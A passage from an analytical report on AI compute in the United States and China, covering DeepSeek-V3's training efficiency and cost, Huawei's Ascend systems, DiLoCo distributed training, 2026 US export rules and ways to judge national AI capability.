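That is close to the 41% that Meta reached with Llama 3 on H100s, but both figures are percentages of the chip's 16-bit peak. Meta trained with 16-bit numbers, while DeepSeek did most of its multiplications at 8 bits, where the chip is twice as fast. Measured against the 8-bit peak, V3's utilisation was only about 20%. Some of the difference arises because V3 is a mixture of experts, which is harder to run efficiently on any chip. Reflection's Beam averaged 18% of the 16-bit peak on newer chips with much faster links. Compared with that, DeepSeek's engineers did very well with the H800.

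Most of V3's low cost came from the type of model. The largest Llama 3 model takes 2,448 billion FLOP per token, almost ten times as much as V3. A company with H100s can get the same saving and can also use DeepSeek's published methods. Such software therefore helps a developer with weaker chips catch up only until competitors adopt it.

Overlap also does little for the speed of a single reply, because the model generates one token at a time. Zhao and colleagues calculated the best possible speed for V3 if communication were the only limit. With 32 tokens per chip, nine experts per token and about 7,000 numbers per token, the two transfers in each layer take:

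(1 + 2) bytes × 32 × 9 × 7,000 / (50 × 10⁹ bytes per second) ≈ 121 microseconds

The software alternates between two groups of tokens, which doubles the time each of the 61 layers takes and brings the total to 14.8 milliseconds per token. This sets a theoretical limit of 67 tokens per second for each user. The limit would be about 1,200 with NVIDIA's GB200 racks, whose links are 18 times as fast. DeepSeek recovered some speed by having V3 predict an extra token at each step and then check it. The prediction was right 80–90% of the time, which made generation 1.8 times as fast.

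### What the $5.6 million leaves out

The technical report became famous for its estimate that training V3 cost $5.576 million. The figure is 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by an assumed rental price of $2 per hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |

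DeepSeek stated that this figure covers only the official training run, not earlier research or the experiments that tested the model's design, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, and it prices the chips as if DeepSeek had rented them for under two months. At $2 per hour, renting the same 2,048 GPUs for a year would cost about $36 million. The post-training stage used outputs from DeepSeek's R1 series of reasoning models, and the 5,000 GPU-hours counted for that stage are probably too few to include developing those models.

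The estimate still shows that a company with about 2,000 restricted chips could carry out one training run of this size, and the hours are consistent with the amount of arithmetic. It doesn't show that such a company could do the research behind the run on that budget, or train a much larger model. DeepSeek's network design could have connected 16,384 GPUs, but Zhao and colleagues write that policy and regulatory constraints kept the network to just over 2,000.

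### Huawei's CloudMatrix 384

Huawei makes its own accelerators, which are slower than NVIDIA's, and compensates by putting more of them on one fast network. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascend 910C chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, compared it in 2025 with NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs:

| | CloudMatrix 384 | GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | 300 | 180 |
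| 16-bit speed per chip (10¹⁵ FLOP/s) | 0.78 | 2.5 |
| Total memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | 576 |
| Link bandwidth per chip, each direction (GB/s) | 350 | 900 |
| Power (kW) | 559 | 145 |

The Huawei system is 1.7 times as fast as the NVIDIA rack, but it uses 5.3 times as many chips and 3.9 times as much power. It therefore needs about 2.3 times as much electricity for the same amount of arithmetic. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, gives a similar factor of 2.5 in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025).

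Bandwidth is less of a problem than the table may suggest. A 910C performs about 2,200 FLOP in the time it takes to send one byte to another chip, compared with about 2,800 for a GB200, so Huawei's links are slightly faster relative to its chips' arithmetic speed. They also connect a larger group of chips. The 910C's ratio is well below the limit of 4,608 FLOP per byte that follows from DeepSeek-V4's bandwidth rule for 16-bit numbers. Huawei's links use thousands of optical modules, which add to the power use, while NVIDIA connects the GPUs in a rack with copper cables.

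IFP argues that comparing whole systems is misleading because a buyer can also connect many NVIDIA racks. It says the comparison should instead rest on performance per dollar and how many chips each side can make. It estimates that the B30A, a reduced Blackwell chip that NVIDIA planned for China, would offer 2.9 times as much performance per dollar as the 910C. The estimate relies on reported specifications and prices, and IFP opposes selling such chips to China. The comparison also depends on the number format. IFP counts five 910Cs as equal to one B300, which fits the B300's 4-bit speed, but at 16 bits about three 910Cs are enough to match it.

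Matching the 16-bit peak of 100,000 GB200s would take about 320,000 Huawei 910Cs in 833 CloudMatrix systems. They would draw about 466 megawatts, compared with 201 for the NVIDIA racks. China may be able to supply this power, since it generates far more electricity than the United States. Reliability could be the harder problem. If each chip failed as often as the GPUs in Meta's 100,000-GPU estimate, the Huawei cluster would have a failure about every six minutes, compared with every 18 minutes for the 100,000 GPUs. Splitting the same batch across more chips would also give each chip a smaller piece, which lowers utilisation. IFP judged in 2025 that Huawei's software was prone to malfunction, especially in large clusters, though it may have improved in the year since.

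### The Ascend 950 and 960

Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 950, performs about 1,000 trillion FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, according to specifications Huawei published in 2025. That is a fifth of the B300's speed. In September 2026 Huawei said that Ascend 950 systems were in commercial use and that it had deployed more than 1,000 systems based on the 910C (TechNode, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026). These systems belong to many customers, so they do not form one large cluster.

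At the same event, Huawei announced a system of 4,096 Ascend 960 chips, with up to 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s at 8 bits. That comes to about 1,950 trillion FLOP/s per chip:

| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Chips needed for 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Ascend 960 | 1,950 | 4,096 |
| B300 | 5,000 | 1,600 |
| Rubin | 17,500 | 457 |

Huawei expects to release the first version of the 960 in early 2027 and another in the third quarter. Each chip would be about twice as fast as the 950 but only a ninth as fast as Rubin, NVIDIA's newest chip, which is a wider gap than the one between the 950 and the B300. Huawei also plans to replace 40,000 optical modules in the 960 system with 5,500 units that are more integrated, which would save over 550 kilowatts, or about 134 watts per chip. These are all Huawei's own figures for hardware that customers can't yet buy.

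### What developers have done with Ascend chips

Journalists often write that a model "runs on" Huawei chips without specifying whether they mean pretraining, post-training or inference. Pretraining is the most demanding stage because it needs thousands of chips to work together for weeks or months. Post-training uses the same forward and backward passes, but often for much less time. Inference, or running a finished model for users, needs no backward pass and can run on many separate groups of chips.

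| Stage | Model and chips | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on Ascend 950s | In production, December 2026 |
| Post-training | DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 910Cs | Reported complete, June 2026 |
| Pretraining | Huawei's Pangu Ultra on 8,192 Ascend chips | Reported complete, 2025 |
| Inference | DeepSeek models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs | Reported plan |
| Training | DeepSeek-V5 on Ascend 950s | Reported plan for 2027 |

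The evidence is strongest for inference. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that Huawei's 910C generated 1,943 tokens per second per chip with DeepSeek-R1, while NVIDIA's H800s in DeepSeek's own service averaged 1,850. The Huawei figure comes from a test and the other from everyday use, so the two chips may not be equally fast in practice, but the gap is clearly much smaller than in large-scale training. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that in December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Ascend 950s. DeepSeek says each chip brings in 118 yuan ($17.60) per hour at off-peak prices. That revenue depends on what users pay as well as the chip's speed, so it can't be compared directly with an NVIDIA chip's speed.

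The post-training result comes from a team that included Huawei and several research institutes in Shenzhen. Feng (2026), in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance*, cites a social media post by the Shenzhen government saying that the team updated all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, instead of the small subset that less demanding methods update. At 16 bytes per parameter, this takes about 26 TB of memory. A thousand 910Cs have 128 TB, so the claim is plausible.

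The result shows that Ascend chips and their software can run the backward pass and weight updates for a very large model. Feng's report contains no utilisation figure, running time or test scores, so it gives little evidence of how efficient the work was. Post-training can also be very short. DeepSeek-V3's took 5,000 GPU-hours, the equivalent of five hours on 1,000 GPUs, while pretraining V3 on 1,000 910Cs would take about six months at 30% utilisation.

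Huawei has pretrained its own models on Ascend chips. In 2025 it reported training Pangu Ultra, a model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens. That took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, three times the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3. For a later mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, Huawei reported 30% utilisation on about 6,000 chips. Ascend chips can therefore pretrain models at the scale of the leading models from 2024, but by the earlier estimate, the largest runs at the end of 2026 use more than 100 times as much compute.

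DeepSeek's own plans are less certain. In September, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company would use at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs for inference and had no current plans to train on them. In November, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026), citing a Chinese financial newspaper, reported that DeepSeek intended to train its next model on Ascend. Li (2026), in *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, described the 950 as the main hardware planned for training. DeepSeek may have changed its plans, or the reports may refer to different chips.

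If DeepSeek used all 160,000 chips for training, three months at 20% of their 8-bit peak would provide about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is 70 times the compute used to train V3 and about a seventh of the estimate for the largest runs at the end of 2026. The delivery date depends on how many chips Huawei can make, and the largest runs will have grown by then.

### DiLoCo: many local updates, few exchanges

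A developer might also have enough chips, but spread across several sites. Ordinary data parallelism works badly over long distances because the sites must exchange gradients after every update. For a model with 70 billion parameters, each exchange is about 280 GB. At one update every 20 seconds, each site would need a connection of at least 112 gigabits per second.

DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, reduces this by letting the sites work alone for long periods. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in 2023. One round works as follows:

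1. Every site starts with the same weights.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the data, typically for 500 updates with AdamW.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved since the start of the round.
4. The sites exchange these changes and average them.
5. A second optimiser applies the average change to the starting weights, and the next round begins from the result.

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00, and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.80. The changes are −0.10 and −0.20, which average −0.15. The second optimiser treats this average as a gradient. With a learning rate of 0.7, it would move the weight to 0.895. In practice it also uses momentum, which adds part of the changes from earlier rounds, so the weight keeps moving in a direction that several rounds have in common.

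With one exchange every 500 updates, the 70-billion-parameter model needs an average of only 0.22 gigabits per second per site, which an ordinary business internet connection can provide. If one site drops out, the others can also continue without it.

The drawback is that the copies drift apart during each round, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. Douillard and colleagues measured this with a 150-million-parameter model and eight sites. All three methods in the table processed the same amount of text:

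| Method | Updates in sequence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, batch eight times larger | 1× | 15.30 |
| DiLoCo, eight sites | 1× | 15.02 |
| Ordinary training, eight times as many updates | 8× | 14.72 |

DiLoCo did better than enlarging the batch, but not as well as making all the updates one after another. Adding sites therefore has the same kind of diminishing returns as enlarging the batch.

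In a 2025 study of how DiLoCo scales, Zachary Charles and colleagues trained models of up to 10 billion parameters. Splitting a run among more sites made the result worse, but this loss in quality shrank as the models grew. With two sites, DiLoCo eventually did slightly better than ordinary data parallelism. It also tolerated larger batches. These results are encouraging for a company with a few large datacentres. They are weaker evidence about a run with dozens of sites, or about models with a trillion parameters, which nobody has tested in this way.

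DiLoCo also doesn't help much if each site is small, because every site has to hold a complete copy of the model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about 26 TB of memory at each site, so each would need hundreds of chips with fast links before it could contribute. Some later methods also divide the model between sites, but then the sites have to exchange activations much more often.

### The largest runs across distant sites

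In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens. Up to 14 servers with eight H100s each took part, on three continents. They exchanged changes every 100 updates and compressed them to 8-bit numbers, which together cut the traffic by a factor of 400. Prime Intellect's technical report gives the utilisation for different distances:

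| Location of the servers | Utilisation (%) |
|---|---|
| No exchange between servers | 43.3 |
| Within the United States | 41.4 |
| United States and Europe | 37.1 |
| Three continents | 36.0 |

Distance therefore reduced useful speed by about a sixth, far less than most engineers would have expected over ordinary internet connections. But INTELLECT-1 was a small run, at about 6 × 10²² FLOP. In 2026, volunteers used a related method to train Covenant-72B over the internet. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which works out to about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. That is eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, but only about 1/4,000 of the estimate for the largest runs at the end of 2026.

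The gap between scattered chips and a leading cluster probably has more to do with money and the number of chips than with the training method. Volunteers and small companies have only a few hundred GPUs, while companies with hundreds of thousands can afford private fibre between their sites. Google, for example, trained its first Gemini models across several datacentres in 2023 with ordinary synchronous updates over its own network. DiLoCo would be most useful to an organisation that has several large clusters but can't connect them well. No one has publicly shown such a run at frontier scale. Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, since separate copies of the model can generate attempts with little communication.

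### US export policy in late 2026

The United States has relaxed its limits on selling some chips to China and tightened those on renting them abroad. In January 2026 BIS moved chips such as NVIDIA's H200, an H100 with more memory, from an effective presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Applicants must show that the sales won't reduce supply to US customers and that the buyers have screening procedures, and the chips must be independently tested in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

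Approvals have led to few deliveries. Companies applied to sell 3.4 million chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), published in November. The released records, dated May 2026, list the approved chips as not yet shipped. In July, a senior official told Congress that exports of H200s had been minimal, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

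China also restricts imports of these chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Chinese regulators were approving imports case by case and that companies had to keep most of their US-licensed chips outside the mainland. NVIDIA sold $2.4 billion of licensed products to China in the quarter ending 25 October, which would be about 80,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each. It then stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (Reuters, 2026).

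BIS (2026) presents its rule on remote access, which took effect on 19 November 2026, as a way to stop companies from getting around the export limits by using datacentres in other countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a datacentre anywhere in the world will provide a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the threshold as a total processing performance of 12 million. Datacentres that already exceed it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-based companies.

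The threshold of twelve million equals about 760 H100s, or only 200 B300s, because the score counts the B300's 4-bit speed in full. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s could do DeepSeek-V3's pretraining arithmetic in under five months. The threshold therefore allows useful training runs, though not large ones by current standards.

A Chinese company could try to stay below the threshold by renting several smaller clusters and joining them with a method such as DiLoCo. However, according to Morrison Foerster, the rule adds up the capacity of linked datacentres, meaning sites that divide work and copy data between them over a network as if they were a single facility. A DiLoCo run across several sites could plausibly meet this definition, but it exchanges so little data that the link might be hard to detect from network traffic alone.

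## How should a country's AI capability be judged?

Export rules count chips, partly because chips are easier to count than skill or data. Ben Buchanan described a broader framework in a 2020 paper for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Machine learning systems, he wrote, "use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data". He called computing power, algorithms and data the AI triad.

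### Why the three scores don't add up

Adding up a country's scores for each input in the triad would misjudge its AI capability, because training a model requires all three. Suppose one country scores 6 out of 10 on every input, while another scores 9 for data, 9 for algorithms and 0 for computing power. Both total 18, but the second can't train a model at all. Buchanan's own example, OpenAI's GPT-3, needed 540 GB of filtered text, an algorithm with 175 billion parameters and days of work on powerful computers.

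Multiplying the scores makes more sense, because better algorithms multiply the effect of compute. But this still leaves out how some of the largest algorithmic gains grow with compute. The gain from the Chinchilla rule is about 15 times as large at 10²⁴ FLOP as at 10²⁰. Any developer can read the rule, but those who can afford larger training runs gain far more from it.

Methods, data and chips also cross borders in different ways. Anyone can read a published method, so it gives its home country an advantage only until others adopt it. A developer can benefit from another country's compute by training a model on the outputs of a stronger foreign one. Developers have to buy, smuggle or rent foreign chips.

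Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, add people as a fourth input. They point out that the inventors of the transformer used about as much data and compute as earlier researchers had. A country could therefore score well on all three parts of the triad and still lack the people to make a similar discovery.

### How much compute does each country have?

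To add up different chips, researchers convert them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. A B300 counts as about 2.5 H100s.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of known AI supercomputer performance, by location (March 2025) | 75% | 15% |
| Chips owned by its companies (H100-equivalents) | over 14 million | 2.5–2.8 million |
| One very large site (H100-equivalents) | 500,000, at the end of 2025 | 80,000, reported plan |
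| Expected chip output in 2026 (B300-equivalents) | 6.89 million | 62,000–160,000 |

The shares by location come from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They searched company announcements and other public records for systems on a single campus, and estimate that they found only 10–20% of the world's capacity. They believe the shares are still broadly representative, but that depends on Chinese systems being about as visible as others. If they had found Chinese capacity at half the rate of capacity elsewhere, China's true share would be about 26%. The figures also use the chips' advertised speed, so they don't account for utilisation.

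The American ownership figure combines two estimates from Epoch AI. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the compute Epoch tracked at the end of 2025, when the world total was about 20 million H100-equivalents. The Chinese figure comes from *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*, in which ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated it from both supply and demand.

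Much of the uncertainty about China's computing power comes from smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025 (90% range), with a median of 660,000. The report's ratios imply that legal purchases and domestic production added about 1.2 million. China's total would then be 1.5 to 2.8 million, which puts ChinaTalk's estimate at the top of the range.

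Estimates based on demand have a different weakness. They divide the amount of AI work Chinese companies seem to do by the share of chips in use at any moment, and that share is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts it anywhere from 10% to 30%. Choosing 30% instead of 10% would cut the estimated number of chips to a third.

The American site in the table is Project Rainier, an Amazon campus that Anthropic uses. The Chinese site is a cluster of 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips that DeepSeek reportedly plans to build, converted at 1,000 trillion 8-bit FLOP/s each. It may not be China's largest, because companies there don't have to announce what they build.

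The production estimates are from the Institute for Progress (IFP), as cited by the Hudson Institute, a think tank that favours strict export controls. They compare the United States with Huawei alone, and IFP's conversion favours NVIDIA. Comparing chips at 16 bits might raise Huawei's figure by two thirds, but Huawei would still produce less than 4% as much as the United States. Much of the output counted as American comes from Taiwan. According to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes roughly 90% of the world's most advanced chips.

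Some popular figures are much less useful. For example, MeriTalk reports that the United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. A count like this gives a small server building the same weight as a campus with hundreds of thousands of accelerators.

### Chips located, owned and rented

*Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (AIAIAI.FYI, December 2026) summarised a Financial Times report that Tencent, a Chinese company, would use 6,000 NVIDIA GB300s in Indonesia. Nscale, a British company, rents them out. The chips would count as Indonesia's if judged by location, probably as Britain's if judged by owner, and as China's if judged by user. The deal involves about 30 times the computing power threshold in the new US rule on remote access, so it may now need a US licence.

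Nobody knows how much compute Chinese companies rent in total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100-equivalents, which is from a quarter to more than three times the compute they own. The upper end is probably far too high, since cloud companies also have many customers in other countries, but even the lower end would be a large addition.

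Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company and doesn't record which country they are in. Its main figure for China covers official purchases by companies based there, with smuggled chips as a separate option. That figure leaves out compute those companies rent abroad. The same method credits OpenAI and Anthropic with very little compute, because they rent almost all of theirs.

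Chips can help another country even when none of its companies rents them. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that American cloud services also give Chinese models a way to reach customers. If we counted chips by location, we would treat those chips purely as an American strength.

Governments also control only part of the compute counted in national totals. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. A government that wanted to use the country's chips for one project would have to buy them, rent them or order companies to hand them over.

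### How much of it goes into frontier models?

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the leading labs inside Google and Meta together used less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest went to cloud customers, smaller developers and the systems that choose posts and ads for users.

OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or 10–15% of the world's working compute. According to a later analysis by Epoch AI, it used roughly half for research and training and half for serving users. About 5–7% of the world's working compute therefore went to developing OpenAI's models, and any single training run used only part of that.

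China's chips are divided too. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the United States had about five times as much compute as China, but that DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's total. It argued that China could catch up or even lead if it concentrated its chips better. China's whole stock is about one and a half times what OpenAI used at the end of 2025, so this is possible in principle. But the chips vary in type and are spread across many places, and ChinaTalk doubts that companies competing so hard would pool them.

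Training compute is closer to what an assessor wants to know. Poleg added up the training compute of the models in Epoch AI's database of notable models and found that the United States and China now account for nearly all of it. The chart, last updated in August 2026, splits a model's compute equally among its developers' countries. It covers only models for which Epoch AI could estimate the compute, so it can miss large runs that companies keep secret. The sum also doesn't show the size of each run, since ten models trained with 10²⁵ FLOP each add up to as much as one trained with 10²⁶.

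### Two countries with 100,000 chips each

Countries with equal totals can differ greatly in compute per model, a distinction OpenAI drew in 2018. Suppose Country A and Country B each have 100,000 H100s. Country A has them in one cluster and reaches 40% utilisation. Country B has ten separate clusters of 10,000 and reaches 25%. The useful capacity available for the largest run, in units of one chip at full speed, is:

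Country A: 100,000 × 0.40 = 40,000

Country B: 10,000 × 0.25 = 2,500

Country A can put 16 times as much compute into its largest run. A factor of 10 comes from having one cluster and a factor of 1.6 from higher utilisation. Over 90 days, the difference is:

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Largest single run (FLOP) | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| All runs together (FLOP) | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |

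Now suppose both countries adopt a new training method. If its compute-equivalent gain is the same at every scale, Country A's advantage stays at 16. If it is a scale-dependent improvement, the advantage grows. Take the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for LSTMs and modern transformers, in which reducible loss falls as C^(−0.067) and C^(−0.093). With the older method, 16 times more compute lowers the reducible loss by 17%. With the newer one, it lowers it by 23%. Measured by how much compute the old method would need to match each country's new model, the gap between them is:

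16^(0.093/0.067) ≈ 47

Neither country has gained any chips, and both use the same algorithm. The figure of 47 is extrapolated from trends in very small models, but any improvement that helps large runs more than small ones will widen the gap.

Country B can narrow the gap in several ways:

| Change in Country B | Country A's advantage |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Raises utilisation to 40% | 10 |
| Joins its ten sites at no cost in speed | 1.6 |
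| Joins them and loses a sixth of its speed | 1.9 |
| Does work that needs no single cluster | 1.6 |

The loss of a sixth is based on INTELLECT-1, a far smaller run, and the table leaves out any loss of model quality from DiLoCo. Some work doesn't need a single cluster, such as serving users, testing research ideas and generating attempts for reinforcement learning. As more compute goes to this work, the ratio of 1.6 applies to more of what the two countries can do.

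Better algorithms could also help Country B, if it had them to itself. To offset a 16-fold disadvantage, its methods would have to be 16 times as efficient as Country A's. That is a lead of four years if efficiency doubles every year, but only about 14 months if it improves tenfold a year. Such a lead would be hard to keep once the methods were published or engineers changed jobs.

Countries also have different mixtures of chips. ChinaTalk describes two imaginary countries, each with 2 million H100-equivalents. "Nvidiana" has 1.55 million chips, with 300,000 of the newest in a few closely linked datacentres. "Huaweiopolis" has about 7 million, most of them older or designed for running models, and its 50,000 newest chips are scattered. ChinaTalk concludes that only Nvidiana could train the next generation of leading models, because Huaweiopolis's chips have slower memory and must exchange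 data more often.

In ordinary synchronous training, slow links waste time but leave the update unchanged. ChinaTalk therefore goes too far in claiming that slow links can stop a model from learning properly because updates arrive out of step. The stronger reasons to expect Huaweiopolis to fall behind are that it has few new chips in any one place, and that millions of weak chips would fail often and use a lot of power.

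### Compute, skill or adoption?

Sastry and colleagues make the best-known case for watching compute. A large training run is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. A few companies dominate the chip supply chain. Governments can keep chips from a buyer, but they can hardly take back a published algorithm. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggest using public information about compute to estimate what developers can do now and in the future. They also write that compute alone doesn't determine AI capabilities, and that specialised systems can do impressive things with little of it.

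They consider compute easy to measure, report and verify. That is true for a company counting its own chips, but much less so for outsiders. Estimates of China's smuggled chips differ by a factor of more than five, and estimates of its rented chips by a factor of 13. Compute may still be easier to measure than the other inputs, since a country's data and talent have no comparable unit.

Another view is that skill can make up for weaker hardware. In *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), ChinaTechNews.com reports a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that contrasts American labs' heavy use of NVIDIA chips with a leaner Chinese approach. DeepSeek-V3 is the best-documented example of this approach.

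Such skill has limits. No engineer can push utilisation above 100%, and rivals with more chips can copy better algorithms.

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, has argued that China could put four or ten times as many chips together, because AI is "a parallel computing problem" and China has cheap energy (quoted in ChinaTalk). Huang has an interest in this argument, since NVIDIA would benefit from looser export controls. He is partly right about the technology, as Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 shows, but China would first have to make those chips. If Huawei produces 1–4% as much computing capacity as American companies this year, the shortage of chips matters more than the difficulty of connecting them.

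In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that major technologies change the balance of power between countries mainly by spreading across the whole economy. Japan led in important parts of electronics in the 1980s, for example, but American companies put computers to wider use. Ding therefore rejects the focus on leading models, and his argument implies that assessors should look at how many firms use AI productively and how many ordinary engineers can adapt it to their work. He has also argued that China is weaker at spreading technologies than at inventing them.

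Others see adoption as China's strength. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, describes a Chinese strategy of open models and rapid deployment across the economy. The Atlantic Council reports that Chinese open models grew from 1.2% of AI use at the end of 2024 to 30% during 2025, and overtook American ones in downloads from Hugging Face.

The 30% is a weak measure of worldwide use. It comes from OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers switch between models, and it doesn't include people who use ChatGPT directly, though OpenAI alone serves around a billion users. A download shows only that someone obtained a model, and much of this use is outside China. Neither figure measures whether Chinese factories, hospitals or banks have become more productive, which is what Ding's argument is about.

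### The measured gap between US and Chinese models

The latest comparisons seem to disagree about how far apart the two countries are:

| Date | Measurement | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Stanford University's AI Index | 2.7% |
| April 2026 | CAISI, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 8 months |
| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | 6% |
| October 2026 | China Daily | about 3% |

The first figure uses scores from Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. Fortune (2026) reports that the best American model scored over 1,300 in May 2023, while the best Chinese model scored below 1,000. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models in five fields. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) comes from China Daily, a state-owned newspaper.

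Expressing the gap between two models as a percentage of their scores can make it look smaller than it is. If the best model has 1,500 points on Arena, a lead of 2.7% is about 40 points, which means people prefer its answer to the other model's roughly 56% of the time. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would leave that preference unchanged but reduce the lead to 1.6%. Many everyday questions are also easy enough for both models to answer well, so votes on them are little help in comparing the models on the hardest work.

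CAISI's scale is easier to interpret, because a difference of 200 points corresponds to three times the odds of solving a given task. CAISI also gives the gap in months, measured by how long ago the best American models reached the same level. This result covers one Chinese model and compares only publicly released models. Still, Brookings also estimates that Chinese models are several months or more behind, and the AI Futures Project expected a gap of three to six months.

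The eight-month gap between American and Chinese models is about as large as you would expect from the difference in compute if both countries had equally good methods. Training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. If algorithms and data add another factor of 2 to 10, effective compute grows 10- to 50-fold a year, or 5- to 14-fold in eight months. American companies own at least five times as much compute as Chinese ones, and OpenAI has at least five times as much as DeepSeek.

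This comparison supports using compute as an indicator, though each number in it could be wrong by a factor of two or more. It also fits a modest version of the argument about skill, in which Chinese developers keep up with the best methods but don't have much better ones. It's harder to reconcile with the idea that efficiency has made up for the shortage of chips.

Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. If a Chinese developer distills an American model, the resulting model's score partly reflects American compute. The developer might stay a few months behind for years but be unable to take the lead, because it needs a stronger model to learn from. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, names smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and distillation as the three American inputs that kept Chinese companies close.

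In November 2026 the US government and American labs moved to restrict all three. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes these as tactics Chinese developers had long relied on. The headline of Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, gives a possible gap of up to nine months. If the gap grows in 2027, that would suggest Chinese progress depended heavily on these inputs. But because the restrictions came together, it would be hard to tell which input mattered most.

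Open publication has the opposite effect. Chinese companies release many of their best models and describe how they built them, so American developers can copy any useful method. This reduces China's advantage from its own discoveries, so the gap between American and Chinese models understates how much Chinese researchers contribute. Open publication also lets a country with no leading developer run a model only months behind the best, if it has enough chips to serve its users.

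Outsiders often can't tell which chips trained a model either. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examined about 4,000 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found no public evidence of the training hardware for more than 40% of them. Zhipu AI was the only well-known lab whose documents mentioned training on Huawei's Ascend chips. A strong Chinese model is therefore not evidence that Chinese chips can train one.

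The hardware and software that run a model can also change its score. Ríos and colleagues cite a test in which GLM-4.6, a Chinese model, scored from about 0% to 85% on difficult science questions, depending on which company's service the testers used. The lowest scores presumably came from faulty set-ups. But they also cite a study in which accuracy varied by up to 9%, partly because of the hardware, and the gap in some of the national comparisons is smaller than that.

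### What to measure

An assessor with limited time would learn most from five measurements:

- **The largest run that one developer could complete in three months.** This needs the number of chips in a usable cluster, their speed in the number format used for training, and their measured utilisation. It shows how large a model the country could train, which a national total can't.
- **Total compute by user, with a range.** The total should include smuggled chips and those rented abroad, and leave out chips at home that serve foreign customers. It determines how many users, experiments and reinforcement learning attempts a country can support.
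- **Chip supply over the next two years.** The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. A country that added no chips for a year at that rate would see its share fall by two thirds.
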